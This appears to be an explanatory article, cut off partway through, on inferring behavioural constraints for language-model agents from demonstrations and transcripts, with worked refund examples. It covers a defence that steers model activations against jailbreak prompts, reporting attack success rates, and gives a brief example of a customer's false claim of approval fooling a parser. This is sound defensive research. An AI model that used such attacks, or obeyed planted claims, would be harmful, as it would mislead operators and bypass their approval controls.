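# Inferring behavioural constraints for language-model agents from demonstrations and transcripts

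## How constraints are inferred from behaviour

Inverse constraint learning is a family of methods that use records of how someone did a task to infer what that person was avoiding. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and reward) developed most of these methods from the late 2010s onwards, for machines that move through small or simulated worlds. They did so because designers find it hard to write down every prohibition and tend to forget the ones that seem too obvious to mention. Companies face the same problem when they give an AI system access to their refunds, files and email.

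Suppose a customer-support operator can settle a disputed refund either by pressing an override button or by sending the case to a supervisor and waiting for approval. Over months of records, the operator never presses the button, although it would have saved time in many cases. The firm may forbid overrides, but the operator might also not know about the button, dislike the paperwork, or enjoy talking to the supervisor. Inverse constraint learning is an attempt to quantify how strongly the absence of overrides in the records favours a prohibition over the other explanations.

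### Agents, demonstrations and constraints

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop by ordinary software. At each turn, the model reads its instructions and everything that has happened so far, then writes the next step, which the software carries out. A step that acts on the world, such as running a command or issuing a refund, is written as a tool call, a structured request that the software can parse. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives a typical formal description, in which the agent's state is the task prompt plus the whole history of earlier actions, tool outputs and observations, and its next action is a tool call, a reasoning step or a final answer. *ProgAgent* (2026) adds that the agent observes only what comes back at each turn, never the full state of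 the system it is working on.

A transcript records every message, tool call and tool output in a session run by an agent or a human operator. A demonstration is a record of someone competent doing a task, which an observer takes as evidence of how to do it. Many transcripts are poor demonstrations because the person or agent in them was confused, careless or new to the job.

A constraint is a limit on what an agent may do that holds whatever the task rewards. The usual way to make this precise is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions in each state. The constrained version adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $\epsilon$, and the agent has to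 solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish hard constraints from soft ones by the size of the budget, which is the limit on the agent's average cost. If costs are never negative, a budget of zero forbids any action that has a cost. A positive budget allows such actions occasionally, as long as the average cost stays within it. For example, a ban on deleting customer records would be a hard constraint, and a cap on the average number of unreviewed refunds would be a soft one.

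In one fixed environment, a low reward often has the same effect as a constraint. The difference appears only when the task changes, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty but not a constraint. Liu and colleagues give a small example, to which we add numbers here. A short route earns 10 and a detour earns 9, yet the expert always takes the detour. An observer can explain this with a constraint that closes the short route, or with a penalty of 1.5 that reduces its value to 8.5. Now suppose that in a new task the detour earns only 8. An agent under the constraint still takes the detour, but an agent with the penalty takes the short route, which is still worth 8.5.

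### The likelihood argument

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, took safe demonstrations that they could score on a known objective, generated better-scoring ways of doing the same tasks, and treated those alternatives as unsafe. They reasoned that a competent demonstrator would have taken a better route unless something ruled it out. This inference leaves a set of candidate constraints with no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a statistical method for ranking them.

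They start from a model of an actor who is competent but imperfect. Let a trajectory $\xi$ be one complete run of states and actions, with total reward $R(\xi)$. The actor picks a trajectory with probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi'} e^{R(\xi')},$$

where $Z$ adds up the same exponential over every feasible trajectory, so that the probabilities sum to one. Good runs are likelier than bad ones, but bad ones still happen. (A multiplier $\beta$ on the reward can make the actor sharper or sloppier. Scobee and Sastry fold it into $R$.)

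Now add a constraint $C$. It removes some trajectories, and the actor chooses among the rest in the same proportions as before. The sum in the denominator shrinks to $Z(C)$, which covers permitted trajectories only. For a set $D$ of $n$ independent demonstrations, the probability becomes

$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{\prod_{i} e^{R(\xi_i)}}{Z(C)^n},$$

as long as no demonstration breaks $C$. If even one does, the probability is zero. The numerator is the same with or without the constraint, so it cancels when we divide one case by the other:

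$$\frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid \text{no constraint})} = \left(\frac{Z}{Z(C)}\right)^n = \frac{1}{(1-p)^n}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that an unconstrained actor would have done something that $C$ forbids. The last step holds because $Z(C)/Z$ is the probability that the unconstrained actor does nothing that $C$ forbids. Scobee and Sastry treat all constraints as equally plausible in advance, so the best explanation is the constraint with the largest $p$ among those that no demonstration violates.

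Suppose the refund operator can use the override in two steps or go through a supervisor in four, at a reward of −1 per step, so the routes are worth −2 and −4. Since $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$, an operator under no constraint uses the override about 88% of the time. The probability of this operator taking the long route ten times in a row is $0.12^{10}$, or about 6 in 10 billion. If a rule forbids overrides, only the long route is left and the same record has a probability of 1, which makes it about 1.7 billion times more likely than without the rule. One case would give a factor of about 8, and three cases nearly 600. Someone who put the odds against the rule at a million to one beforehand should, after ten cases, put the odds in its favour at roughly 1,700 to 1.

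The strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on $p$, the probability that an unconstrained operator would choose the behaviour. If there were a third way of settling the dispute, so laborious that it was worth −10, an unconstrained operator would choose it about 3 times in 10,000. Ten demonstrations without it would make a rule against it only 1.003 times more likely. The absence of a behaviour is evidence of a prohibition only where the behaviour was available and attractive, which is the main difficulty in applying the likelihood to real operator logs.

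If every combination of states and actions counts as a possible constraint, the formula always gives the highest likelihood to the one that forbids everything the demonstrators did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by restricting the candidates to single states, single actions and single features (a feature is any measured property of a step, such as the colour of the ground underfoot). In each round, their greedy algorithm adds the candidate that rules out the most remaining probability without ruling out any demonstration. It stops when the next addition would improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour by less than a threshold that the user sets. After any number of rounds, the algorithm is guaranteed to have ruled out at least 63% of the probability that the best possible set of that many constraints would rule out.

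On a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that didn't help reach the goal in the bottom-right corner. It inferred more false constraints at lower thresholds and fewer with more demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle from the walking paths alone, but it also marked three patches of open floor as off limits. They had first estimated the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, a baseline that operator logs rarely include.

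### Alternating between a policy and a constraint

Checking candidates one by one is feasible on a grid. It is hopeless for a simulated robot whose state has 113 continuous dimensions, such as the four-legged "Ant" that Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used. They kept the likelihood and replaced the list of candidates with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, which outputs a number near 1 for a permitted state and action and near 0 for a forbidden one. Training goes round a loop:

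1. With the current network fixed, train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while staying almost entirely within what the network permits.
2. Run that policy and collect its trajectories.
3. Adjust the network so that it rates the expert's steps as more permissible and the policy's own steps as less so. A small extra term pulls all ratings towards 1, to keep the set of prohibitions small.
4. Go back to the beginning with the new network.

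Early in training, the policy takes whichever shortcut gives the most reward. The expert did not take that shortcut, so the network learns to mark it as forbidden, and the next policy has to find another route. Where the policy and the expert do the same thing, the upward and downward adjustments to the network cancel. The process converges when the policy behaves like the expert.

The main result is that an inferred constraint can transfer to other robots. Anwar and colleagues barred the Ant from a region behind its starting point, inferred that constraint from demonstrations, and then imposed it on a simple point-like robot with a different reward and on an Ant with two disabled legs. Both reached expert-level performance. Two comparison methods, a plain classifier and a variant of a well-known imitation-learning algorithm, produced no violations on the new robots but earned less reward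 than agents trained without constraints, because they had forbidden too much. The imitation variant had done just as well as the new method on the original robot, so testing only there would have missed the problem. To make the transfer to the point robot possible, the experimenters retrained the network on the Ant's horizontal position alone, which meant deciding in advance which two of the 113 numbers the constraint could depend on.

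The loop also has to run policies that do not yet respect the constraint, which can do real damage outside a simulator. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids running such policies by fitting a model of the local dynamics to the safe demonstrations. The method uses this model to generate trajectories that are close to the expert's but have higher reward, and treats them as examples of what the constraint rules out. In simulated robot control, this produced safer policies than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets, and it needed less data.

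### Too many explanations

If two constraints differ only in places the expert never went, the demonstrations cannot show which is the true one, and a bigger network or a longer training run does not help. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single curved path from start to finish and three different forbidden regions, each of which fully explains the path.

Some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver avoiding trees in a forest. The true constraint is the location of the trees, but a careful driver also avoids any combination of position and speed from which a crash is unavoidable, so safe demonstrations never enter that larger region either. The researchers prove that the two constraints have the same optimal behaviour, and that an idealised version of the method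 recovers the larger one. How much larger it is depends on the car's brakes. The learned constraint therefore reflects both the trees and the demonstrator's car, and it would restrict a car with better brakes more than necessary.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, narrow the field by observing several tasks at once. They describe inference as a game. One player chooses policies that maximise reward within the current constraint. The other picks the constraint $c$ that most penalises those policies relative to the expert's, which with $K$ tasks means maximising

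$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^{E}, c) \big],$$

where $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and $\pi_k$ and $\pi_k^E$ are the learner's and the expert's policies for task $k$. With a single task, the second player does best by forbidding everything the expert left alone. With many tasks and one shared constraint, that stops working, because a corridor the expert ignores on the way to one goal is the corridor the expert uses to reach another.

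Kim and colleagues' clearest test was a maze with ten goals, in which the simulated robot could walk through walls but was penalised for it. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the goals. Training ten separate networks and pooling their outputs did not help, but one network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real layout. To recover the constraint exactly, they would need as many distinct optimal experts as there are pairs of states and actions, which is 648 for Scobee and Sastry's small grid with its eight directions of movement. They regard exact recovery as the wrong goal and prove the weaker result that, with enough tasks drawn from the same source, the learned constraint gives policies that are on average nearly as safe and as rewarding as the expert's on new tasks from that source.

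The methods above assume that the reward for each task is known. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to remove that requirement. It summarises each demonstrator's policy by how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, and assumes that every hidden cost is a weighted sum of these features. If two policies each stay within the cost limits, any mixture of them therefore does too. Suppose one operator issues ten refunds and two discounts a week, another issues two refunds and ten discounts, and both are within the rules. Then issuing six of each must also be within the rules, whatever the weights and limits are and whatever either operator was trying to achieve. Issuing ten of each is not a mixture of the two policies, so it isn't guaranteed to be within the rules.

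Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the convex hull of the demonstrations, which is the set of all their mixtures, is safe. They also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some rewards and constraints fit the demonstrations but make that policy a violation. In a simulated four-way road junction, they learned constraints from left and right turns and then used them to find policies for driving straight on. These policies stayed safe, and with around 200 demonstrations they also performed well. When the optimiser found no policy inside the safe set, the system fell back on a controller that stops before the junction and stays there. Policies from methods that inferred a reward instead of constraints mostly avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances.

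Kim and colleagues object that this approach confines the learner to recombining what it has already seen, so it may do very badly on a new task. That seems right, but the guarantee depends on this restriction. Their method permits more because it assumes that the rewards are known and that there is a sensible class of constraints to choose from.

### Three assumptions that language agents strain

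These methods need a reward that the observer knows or, if the reward is unknown, demonstrators who want different things. Assuming a known reward is still standard, and Zhang and colleagues do so in their main setting. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, call the assumption restrictive and relax it by sorting unlabelled demonstrators into groups with different preferences while inferring the constraints they share. In a six-by-six grid, with ten paths from walkers who liked grass and ten from walkers who liked rocks, their algorithm identified the forbidden water squares but also marked as forbidden several harmless squares that neither group had visited.

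Tasks done through text and tool calls seldom have a reward to write down. Agent developers often use a pass-or-fail check at the end of the task instead, as *ProgAgent* does, and this gives every successful route the same score. If there are a hundred equally good ways to finish a job, ten demonstrations that avoid one of them make a prohibition on it only about 1.1 times as likely. Using the wrong reward can also distort the inference. If the refund operator likes the supervisor's company, so that the long route is really worth −1, the factor of 1.7 billion falls to about 23, and nobody could detect the mistake from the log.

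The demonstrator also has to be close to optimal. A passed-up shortcut is evidence of a rule only if the actor would otherwise have noticed the shortcut and usually taken it. Halving the operator's sensitivity to reward raises the probability of the ten long-route cases occurring without a rule from 6 in 10 billion to 2 in a million, which is still strong evidence. But if the operator has never heard of the override button, the true $p$ is zero and the log carries no information about a rule. Accidental violations also cause problems. Scobee and Sastry's method drops a constraint entirely if a single demonstration violates it, and months of real transcripts will contain slips. When Kim and colleagues tested experts whose movements included random noise, they no longer recovered the exact constraint, although the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and earned more reward. Habits shared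 by a whole support team are a more serious defect than random noise in a robot's joints.

The methods differ in what their constraints apply to. Scobee and Sastry list the states of a grid, Lindner and colleagues start from a supplied feature list, and Anwar and colleagues cut 113 dimensions to two before transferring to the point robot. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) writes the same formulas for text, with textual states and text outputs as actions. But when the state is the entire history of a session, almost no two sessions share one. A rule about a single state then covers almost no probability, so $p$ is close to zero and no number of demonstrations will support it. Only a rule that groups many histories, such as all those in which a payment goes out without approval, can accumulate evidence, and someone has to choose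 the groups before the inference starts.

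## Choosing how to represent a transcript

The state a language-model agent acts on is everything in the session so far. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) formalises this as a sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), with each action adding one token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible sequences of two tokens and about $10^{47}$ of ten. A support session can contain many thousands of tokens.

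The structure of this space is a bigger problem than its size. On a grid, a robot that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right can end up on the same square, so an observer can pool what the two did next. Two transcripts that differ in a single customer's name can never reach the same state again, because every later state still contains the difference. The sessions therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin. A log of 1,000 sessions with 40 steps each holds close to 40,000 states, and nearly all of them occur once. An observer can learn almost nothing from a single visit about what an operator tends to do in that state, let alone what the operator avoids.

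A state machine inferred from transcripts can be huge and predict poorly even after names and numbers are stripped out. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduced every message in twelve public collections of agent transcripts to a short label, such as the name of the tool, which left between 6 and 42 labels per collection. RPNI, a standard algorithm for inferring state machines, still produced 59,510 states from one set of coding sessions before its two-minute limit ran out. Predictions of the next label from RPNI's states had an average cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 3.40 bits per step over five collections. Predictions from the overall frequency of each label, which ignore the history, averaged 2.44 bits, and predictions from the previous label alone averaged 0.93.

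A usable representation has to merge histories, which means replacing each history $h$ with a short description $g(h)$ that other histories can share. *A Trace-Based, Memory-Constrained Theory of Agentic AI* (Koohestani et al., 2025) uses such a function to map an agent's full configurations to a finite set of states. For learning prohibitions, $g$ must also merge two histories $h$ and $h'$ only if the true rule gives the same verdict on the same action after either one. If $g$ merges too little, descriptions rarely repeat and there is nothing to count. If it merges a case where an action is permitted with one where it is forbidden, no rule written in terms of $g$ can distinguish them, however long the log is.

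### The whole text as the state

Chua, Wang and Yao merge nothing in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*. Their state is the full dialogue and their action is the next token. From a set $D^+$ of good runs and a set $D^-$ of bad ones, they propose to learn a reward $R_\theta$ and $K$ cost functions $C_k$ together, by maximising

$$\sum_{\tau^+ \in D^+} \log P_\theta(\tau^+) \;-\; \sum_{\tau^- \in D^-} \log P_{\theta,\phi}(\tau^-) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_k(s_t,a_t)\Big] - H_k \Big)^2 .$$

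The probability of a good run is proportional to the exponential of its discounted reward, much as in Scobee and Sastry's model. For a bad run, the exponent is the reward minus the weighted costs, so the learner can make the run improbable by lowering the reward of its steps or raising their cost. The last term pulls the average cost of the current policy $\pi$ towards a budget $H_k$, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Because the difference is squared, the term, oddly for a safety limit, penalises falling below the budget as much as exceeding it by the same amount.

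The experiment is far smaller than this framework. An agent crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the other. It reads sentences of the form "You are in room (x, y)" and replies with one of four moves. One cell is dangerous, and the experimenters add another after 100 rounds of training. They fix the reward by hand and learn only the constraint, as a table with one number for each move in each of the 25 rooms. The training target is 0 for every step of a good run and 1 for every step of a bad run, including the harmless steps before the danger. A first move that occurs in both kinds of run will therefore get a value between 0 and 1, and the learned table had slightly raised values for some safe moves.

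The experimenters compared this table with no constraint and with a hand-coded constraint that marks exactly the dangerous moves. They repeated the comparison with DistilBERT, a small language model, in place of the tabular agent. A single episode can contain several violations.

| Agent and constraint | Violations per episode, before → after the new danger | Safe arrivals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
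| Table, learned | 0.83 → 1.52 | 21% → 23% |
| Table, none | 1.76 → 2.59 | 16% → 19% |
| Table, hand-coded | 1.10 → 1.86 | 21% → 21% |
| DistilBERT, learned | 0 → 0 | 20% → 20% |
| DistilBERT, none | 1.34 → 2.18 | 30% → 29% |
| DistilBERT, hand-coded | 0.08 → 0.04 | 90% → 90% |

The learned table roughly halved violations before the change and still reduced them afterwards, but results varied enough across the ten trials that those of the three tabular agents overlapped. The hand-coded constraint is correct by construction, yet the agent using it still broke it more than once per episode. Chua and colleagues attribute that agent's rise in violations after the change to their simplified training algorithm, which struggled to find safe paths. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of how good the learned constraint is. The "after" column also doesn't test generalisation, because training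 continued on fresh demonstrations that already accounted for the new danger.

DistilBERT's zero violations are weak evidence of good performance, because an agent that never moves also breaks no rules. With DistilBERT, the agent arrived safely in only 20% of episodes, compared with 90% under the hand-coded constraint. The reported standard deviation of 0.4 around a mean of 0.2 is what ten trials would give if two always succeeded and eight never did.

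Despite the paper's title, none of its experiments inferred a constraint in natural language. They tested a table of numbers and then a fine-tuned classifier, although the framework does include a mapping from written rules to cost functions. The experiments also avoided the problem of histories that never repeat, because the sentence naming the room describes the grid completely and the same 25 sentences recur in every run. In a real support session, a classifier that reads the full text has to learn which differences between transcripts matter. It may do so with enough labelled violations, but nobody can then inspect it to see which cases it treats as the same.

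### The model's activations

A language model already condenses its input into lists of numbers, called activations. Each layer produces such a list as the model processes a text, and later layers use it to compute the next token. In Llama2-7B, each list has 4,096 entries. Texts with similar meanings often have similar activations even when their wording differs, so limits on activations can cover many histories at once.

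Chen and colleagues look for such limits with a method they call the Safety Polytope. They start from the geometry of Lindner and colleagues, who took their features as given. Here a small extra layer, the concept encoder, turns the activations into a sparse list of features $f$. A facet is one linear limit on those features,

$$w_k \cdot f \le b_k ,$$

and the polytope is the region in which all $K$ limits hold. A text counts as unsafe if it breaks any one of them.

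Computing an exact hull, as Lindner and colleagues did, is infeasible in thousands of dimensions. Chen and colleagues instead fit the facets as a classifier, using texts that carry a safe or unsafe label. Leaving out the terms that keep the weights small and the features sparse, they minimise

$$\sum_{\text{safe}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\kappa + w_k \cdot f - b_k\big]_+ \;+\; \sum_{\text{unsafe}} \big[\kappa - w_z \cdot f + b_z\big]_+ ,$$

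where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise, $\kappa$ is a safety margin, and $z$ is the facet assigned to that unsafe text. A safe text adds to the loss if it comes too close to any facet, while an unsafe text has to cross only its own. This matches how prohibitions work, since acceptable conduct satisfies every rule and a violation needs to break only one. The price is Lindner and colleagues' guarantee: the boundary now depends on labelled violations and on how well the classifier fits them.

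To enforce the limits, the system checks the activations before the model produces each token. If they lie outside the polytope, the system searches for the closest activations inside and overwrites the layer with them, and the model then finishes computing the token. Chen and colleagues trained the facets on three kinds of attack (prompts designed to extract harmful answers) and tested them on nine. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama2-7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% on Ministral-8B and from 27.57% to 11.81% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a standard exam-style benchmark barely changed, but with the limits enforced, many attack prompts made Ministral-8B produce incoherent text.

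In one comparison, using the same polytope to reject requests instead of to steer the model cut Ministral's exam score from 63.4% to 28.5%, because the boundary also blocked a large share of harmless questions. Steering hid that error, presumably because a small correction to the activations of a harmless question seldom changes the answer. An agent's tool call, such as a refund, either goes through or doesn't, so a boundary that works well for steering text could block far too many calls when used as a gate.

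The facets are partly interpretable. Although the training labels included no categories of harm, one facet responded most to bullying, another to sexual content and a third to kidnapping. These are topics, and many operator rules do not depend on topic. Whether a refund is allowed may depend on an approval recorded twenty messages earlier, and the refund call looks the same with or without it. The activations may well carry that information, but Chen and colleagues tested only text responses, not tool use. The learned limits are also specific to one model, so a company that changes models has to fit them again. A company that rents a closed model usually cannot access its activations.

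### Events and predicates

An engineer can also do the condensing by hand and decide in advance which facts about a step might matter. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, reduce each step to a record with eight fields. The design adapts contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by who is involved, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it passes. Suppose a transcript contains a tool call that refunds €180 on order 48213 through the override route, after a customer complained about a broken lamp. The record might look like this:

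| Field | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | support agent | session record |
| Action | refund by override | arguments of the tool call |
| Data | payment, over €100 | arguments of the tool call |
| Recipient | the customer who placed the order | order database |
| Purpose | settle a complaint | customer's message |
| Authorisation | none | approval system |
| Context | damaged goods | customer's message |
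| Tool | payments | name of the tool call |

A predicate is a yes-or-no test on these values, and a rule assigns a decision to events that satisfy a few predicates. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses any action in which the data are confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation. Because each field has a short, fixed list of values, a program can check whether two rules with opposite decisions could apply to the same event. With five values per field, there are 390,625 possible events but only 7,740 rules that test for one particular value in each of up to three fields, which is few enough to score one by one. A single rule, such as "refund over €100 without authorisation", covers thousands of histories.

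The weakness is that someone has to choose the fields. Suppose a log contains 1,000 large refunds, all approved by supervisors, and the engineer leaves out the authorisation field. Approved and unapproved refunds then produce identical records. The likelihood method discards a rule against large refunds because all 1,000 demonstrations contradict it, and the firm's actual rule, which forbids large refunds without approval, can't be expressed. Labels don't solve the problem. If 900 approved refunds are labelled "acceptable" and 100 unapproved ones "violation", a learner without the field can either allow them all and miss 100 violations, or forbid them all and wrongly block 900 acceptable refunds. Collecting ten times as much data wouldn't change the proportions. With the field restored, a single predicate separates the two groups.

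Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their system revises its rules as feedback comes in but cannot represent a failure that depends on a property outside its schema. In an ordinary company, the missing property is often something no transcript records, such as a phone call to the supervisor or a customer's history of fraud. An engineer who finds approved and rejected cases with identical records should look for such unrecorded information before collecting more logs.

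Filling in the fields can introduce errors. The tool's name can be copied from the call, but purpose and context usually appear only in prose, so Nguyen and colleagues use a language model to parse them and tell it to write "unknown" where the text doesn't state them. If a customer types "your supervisor has already agreed to this", a parser might record an approval that never happened. Reading that field from the approval system avoids the problem. Negative tests also need to account for "unknown". A rule that allows emails whose recipient is not external will allow a recipient of unknown affiliation, unless the rule also excludes "unknown".

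### State machines recovered from traces

Each event describes one step. A state machine, also called an automaton, records which steps follow which. Its states represent stages of the work, and its arrows represent the steps that lead from one stage to the next.

Cho and colleagues build their state machine from the tree of label sequences, in which every distinct history has its own state, by merging all states that the same label leads into. For the sequence user, search, edit, search, execute, the tree has two search states, one before the edit and one after. Merging them creates a loop from search to edit and back, so the machine accepts sessions with any number of edits, including sessions it was not built from. They then drop arrows that occur only once in the data, unless the arrow is the only way out of its state. The machine always has one more state than there are labels, which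 gave between 7 and 43 states across the twelve collections.

These machines describe agent behaviour well. In each collection, they followed an average of at least 99.7% of the steps in sessions that were not used to build them. In a test on eight collections, they rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real sequences whose steps had been shuffled. One machine built from the sessions of four language models followed all four without error, which suggests that the tools, tasks and prompts determine the order of steps more than the model does.

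A machine that predicts behaviour this accurately still doesn't separate allowed behaviour from forbidden behaviour. Cho and colleagues tested whether the share of steps that a machine can follow distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores worse than a randomly chosen successful one, was about 0.50, no better than chance. This is hardly surprising, because they built the machines from both successful and failed runs, so the machines include agents' common mistakes.

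Using outcome labels improves the results. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on runs with known outcomes, using how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were and how often errors occurred there, and how surprising the run's steps were. On ATBench, a collection of agent transcripts labelled safe or unsafe, the AUROC rose to 0.894. Regrouping the labels by outcome, instead of merging by the last step alone, also improved failure prediction, most of all on ATBench. The states are a convenient place to collect evidence about violations, but that evidence comes from the labels.

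A machine built only from acceptable sessions would contain no known violations, but its missing arrows would be ambiguous in the same way as the missing overrides in the refund operator's log. Cho and colleagues calculate that about 693 sessions are enough to see every arrow in their coding machine at least once, with 95% confidence, if each arrow occurs in at least 1% of sessions. An arrow still missing after that many sessions is probably rare or nonexistent, but not necessarily forbidden.

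The merging also discards the earlier steps that many approval rules depend on. When Cho and colleagues altered single steps in real sequences, the machines rejected between 77% and 100% of substitutions, insertions and swaps, but as few as 61% of deletions. Skipping an approval is a deletion. Suppose small refunds go directly from looking up the order to paying, while large ones need an approval in between. Because the machine checks only whether each step may follow the one before, and paying may follow a lookup, it accepts a large refund without approval. Giving large refunds their own label fixes this example, but the fix fails if the operator writes a note between the approval and the payment, because the state then records only the note.

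*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (Yang, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) puts more domain knowledge into the states. Its agent diagnoses faults in IT systems, and the paper calls the simplified model of the agent's behaviour a digital-twin decision process. In one version, the state lists the agent's current verdict on every component (normal, primary failure or knock-on failure) and the action is the next component to examine. Another version adds each component's type. Neither version works in a system whose components have different names. A third version replaces the names with distances in the network, such as how far the next component is from the one that raised the alarm.

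From 819 transcripts of 12 fault scenarios, they learn a reward by contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, which compares whole runs instead of assuming that the demonstrator was good. A language model acting as judge scores the runs. For every pair in which run $\tau_j$ ranks above run $\tau_i$, training raises the predicted probability of that ranking,

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}},$$

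where $\hat R(\tau)$ adds up the learned rewards of a run's steps. If the better run has a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 1, the model gives the correct ranking a probability of 88%. A policy trained on this reward then advises the original agent, by suggesting components to examine or by reordering and pruning the agent's own list.

On six test scenarios, the versions with types and with distances produced statistically significant improvements, but the version with names alone did not. All three versions helped on software-engineering faults without retraining, and the distance version helped most. The same lesson applies to support logs, where "the account that the caller has verified" will recur in next month's sessions but account 48213 probably won't.

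Yang and colleagues, however, learn a reward for good diagnosis. One could rank compliant runs above violating ones and apply the same formula, but the result would still be a sum rather than a constraint, so six useful steps worth 1 each would outweigh a violation worth −5.

### Rules about order and running totals

The right representation also depends on the form of the rule. One event is enough to check a ban on deleting customer records. Checking "No large refund before approval" requires the order of actions, and checking "No more than €500 in unreviewed refunds per day" requires a running total. An event schema that records only the current step can handle only the first rule, unless each event also includes a summary of the past.

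In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025; a different Cho) infer rules about the order of events for simulated and real robots. They write the rules in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In one task, a simulated agent must always avoid red regions and must avoid blue regions until it has reached a green one. The method follows the two-player game of Kim and colleagues. One player is a genetic algorithm, which creates new formulas by swapping and altering parts of existing ones. It scores each formula by the share of runs by policies from earlier rounds that break it, sets the score to zero if any demonstration breaks it, and penalises long formulas. The other player trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the highest-scoring formula, and that policy's runs are then used in the next round.

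Checking a rule about the order of events requires only a small part of the history. Cho, Jang and Park convert each formula into an automaton that tracks how far the rule has progressed, and add its current state to the robot's own. The refund rule needs only one flag, which starts as "not approved" and switches when an approval arrives, so that each later refund can be checked against it. Unlike the last-step machines, the flag still works when any number of notes come between the approval and the refund. In practice, each order should have its own flag that resets once the refund is paid, or one approval would cover every refund for the rest of the session.

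In standard temporal logic, "no refund until approval" is false for a session in which no approval ever comes, even if nobody issued a refund. The rule needs the related operator "release", which keeps the ban in force unless an approval lifts it. A learner limited to "until" would have to reject the rule, because ordinary sessions without an approval would violate it.

From 20 demonstrations of the coloured-region task, the method recovered nearly the right formula, with distance limits of 0.205 and 0.267 where the true ones were 0.2 and 0.25. Runs that fully obeyed this formula broke the true rule 1.3% of the time. When the rule was to visit red, green and blue in that order, runs that fully obeyed the learned formula broke the true rule 18.5% of the time. In new environments, the method had a lower violation rate than all five comparison methods, most of which broke the true rules in more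 than 85% of runs. Its rate still reached 63.3% when a robot had to insert a peg into a steeply tilted hole. Most of those violations were slight, and some came from a training method that lets the policy violate the constraint a little in exchange for reward.

The experimenters gave every method the features that the true rules depend on, such as the distance to the nearest red region. The search for a formula therefore began with the features already chosen, and choosing them is the hardest step for a support log. Including irrelevant features also enlarges the search quickly, because the method starts with $6d + 8d^2$ formulas for $d$ features, or 860 for ten.

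To check a limit on a running total, the representation needs a counter rather than a flag. Ten refunds of €90 each comply with a limit of €100 per refund but add up to €900. The constrained Markov decision process already sums costs, but its budget limits the average over many runs, while a daily cap has to hold every day. The engineer must also decide what the counter covers. If an operator handles eight sessions a day, a separate count for each session can miss a breach of the daily cap, so the representation has to link sessions by operator, customer or account.

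### A procedure for choosing

For most tool-using agents, the best starting point is to represent a transcript as events with predicates, adding flags and counters where a rule depends on earlier events. Events can be counted, people can inspect them, and they don't depend on one model's internals. The main exception is rules about tone or harmful content, which few useful event fields capture. For these rules, a classifier on text or activations may work better if labelled violations are available. The following steps turn a set of transcripts into a representation that inference methods can use.

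1. Collect pairs of cases that are as similar as possible except that one is acceptable and the other is not. People who do the job can usually supply a dozen. Convert both members of each pair. If their records come out identical, add the field that separates them.
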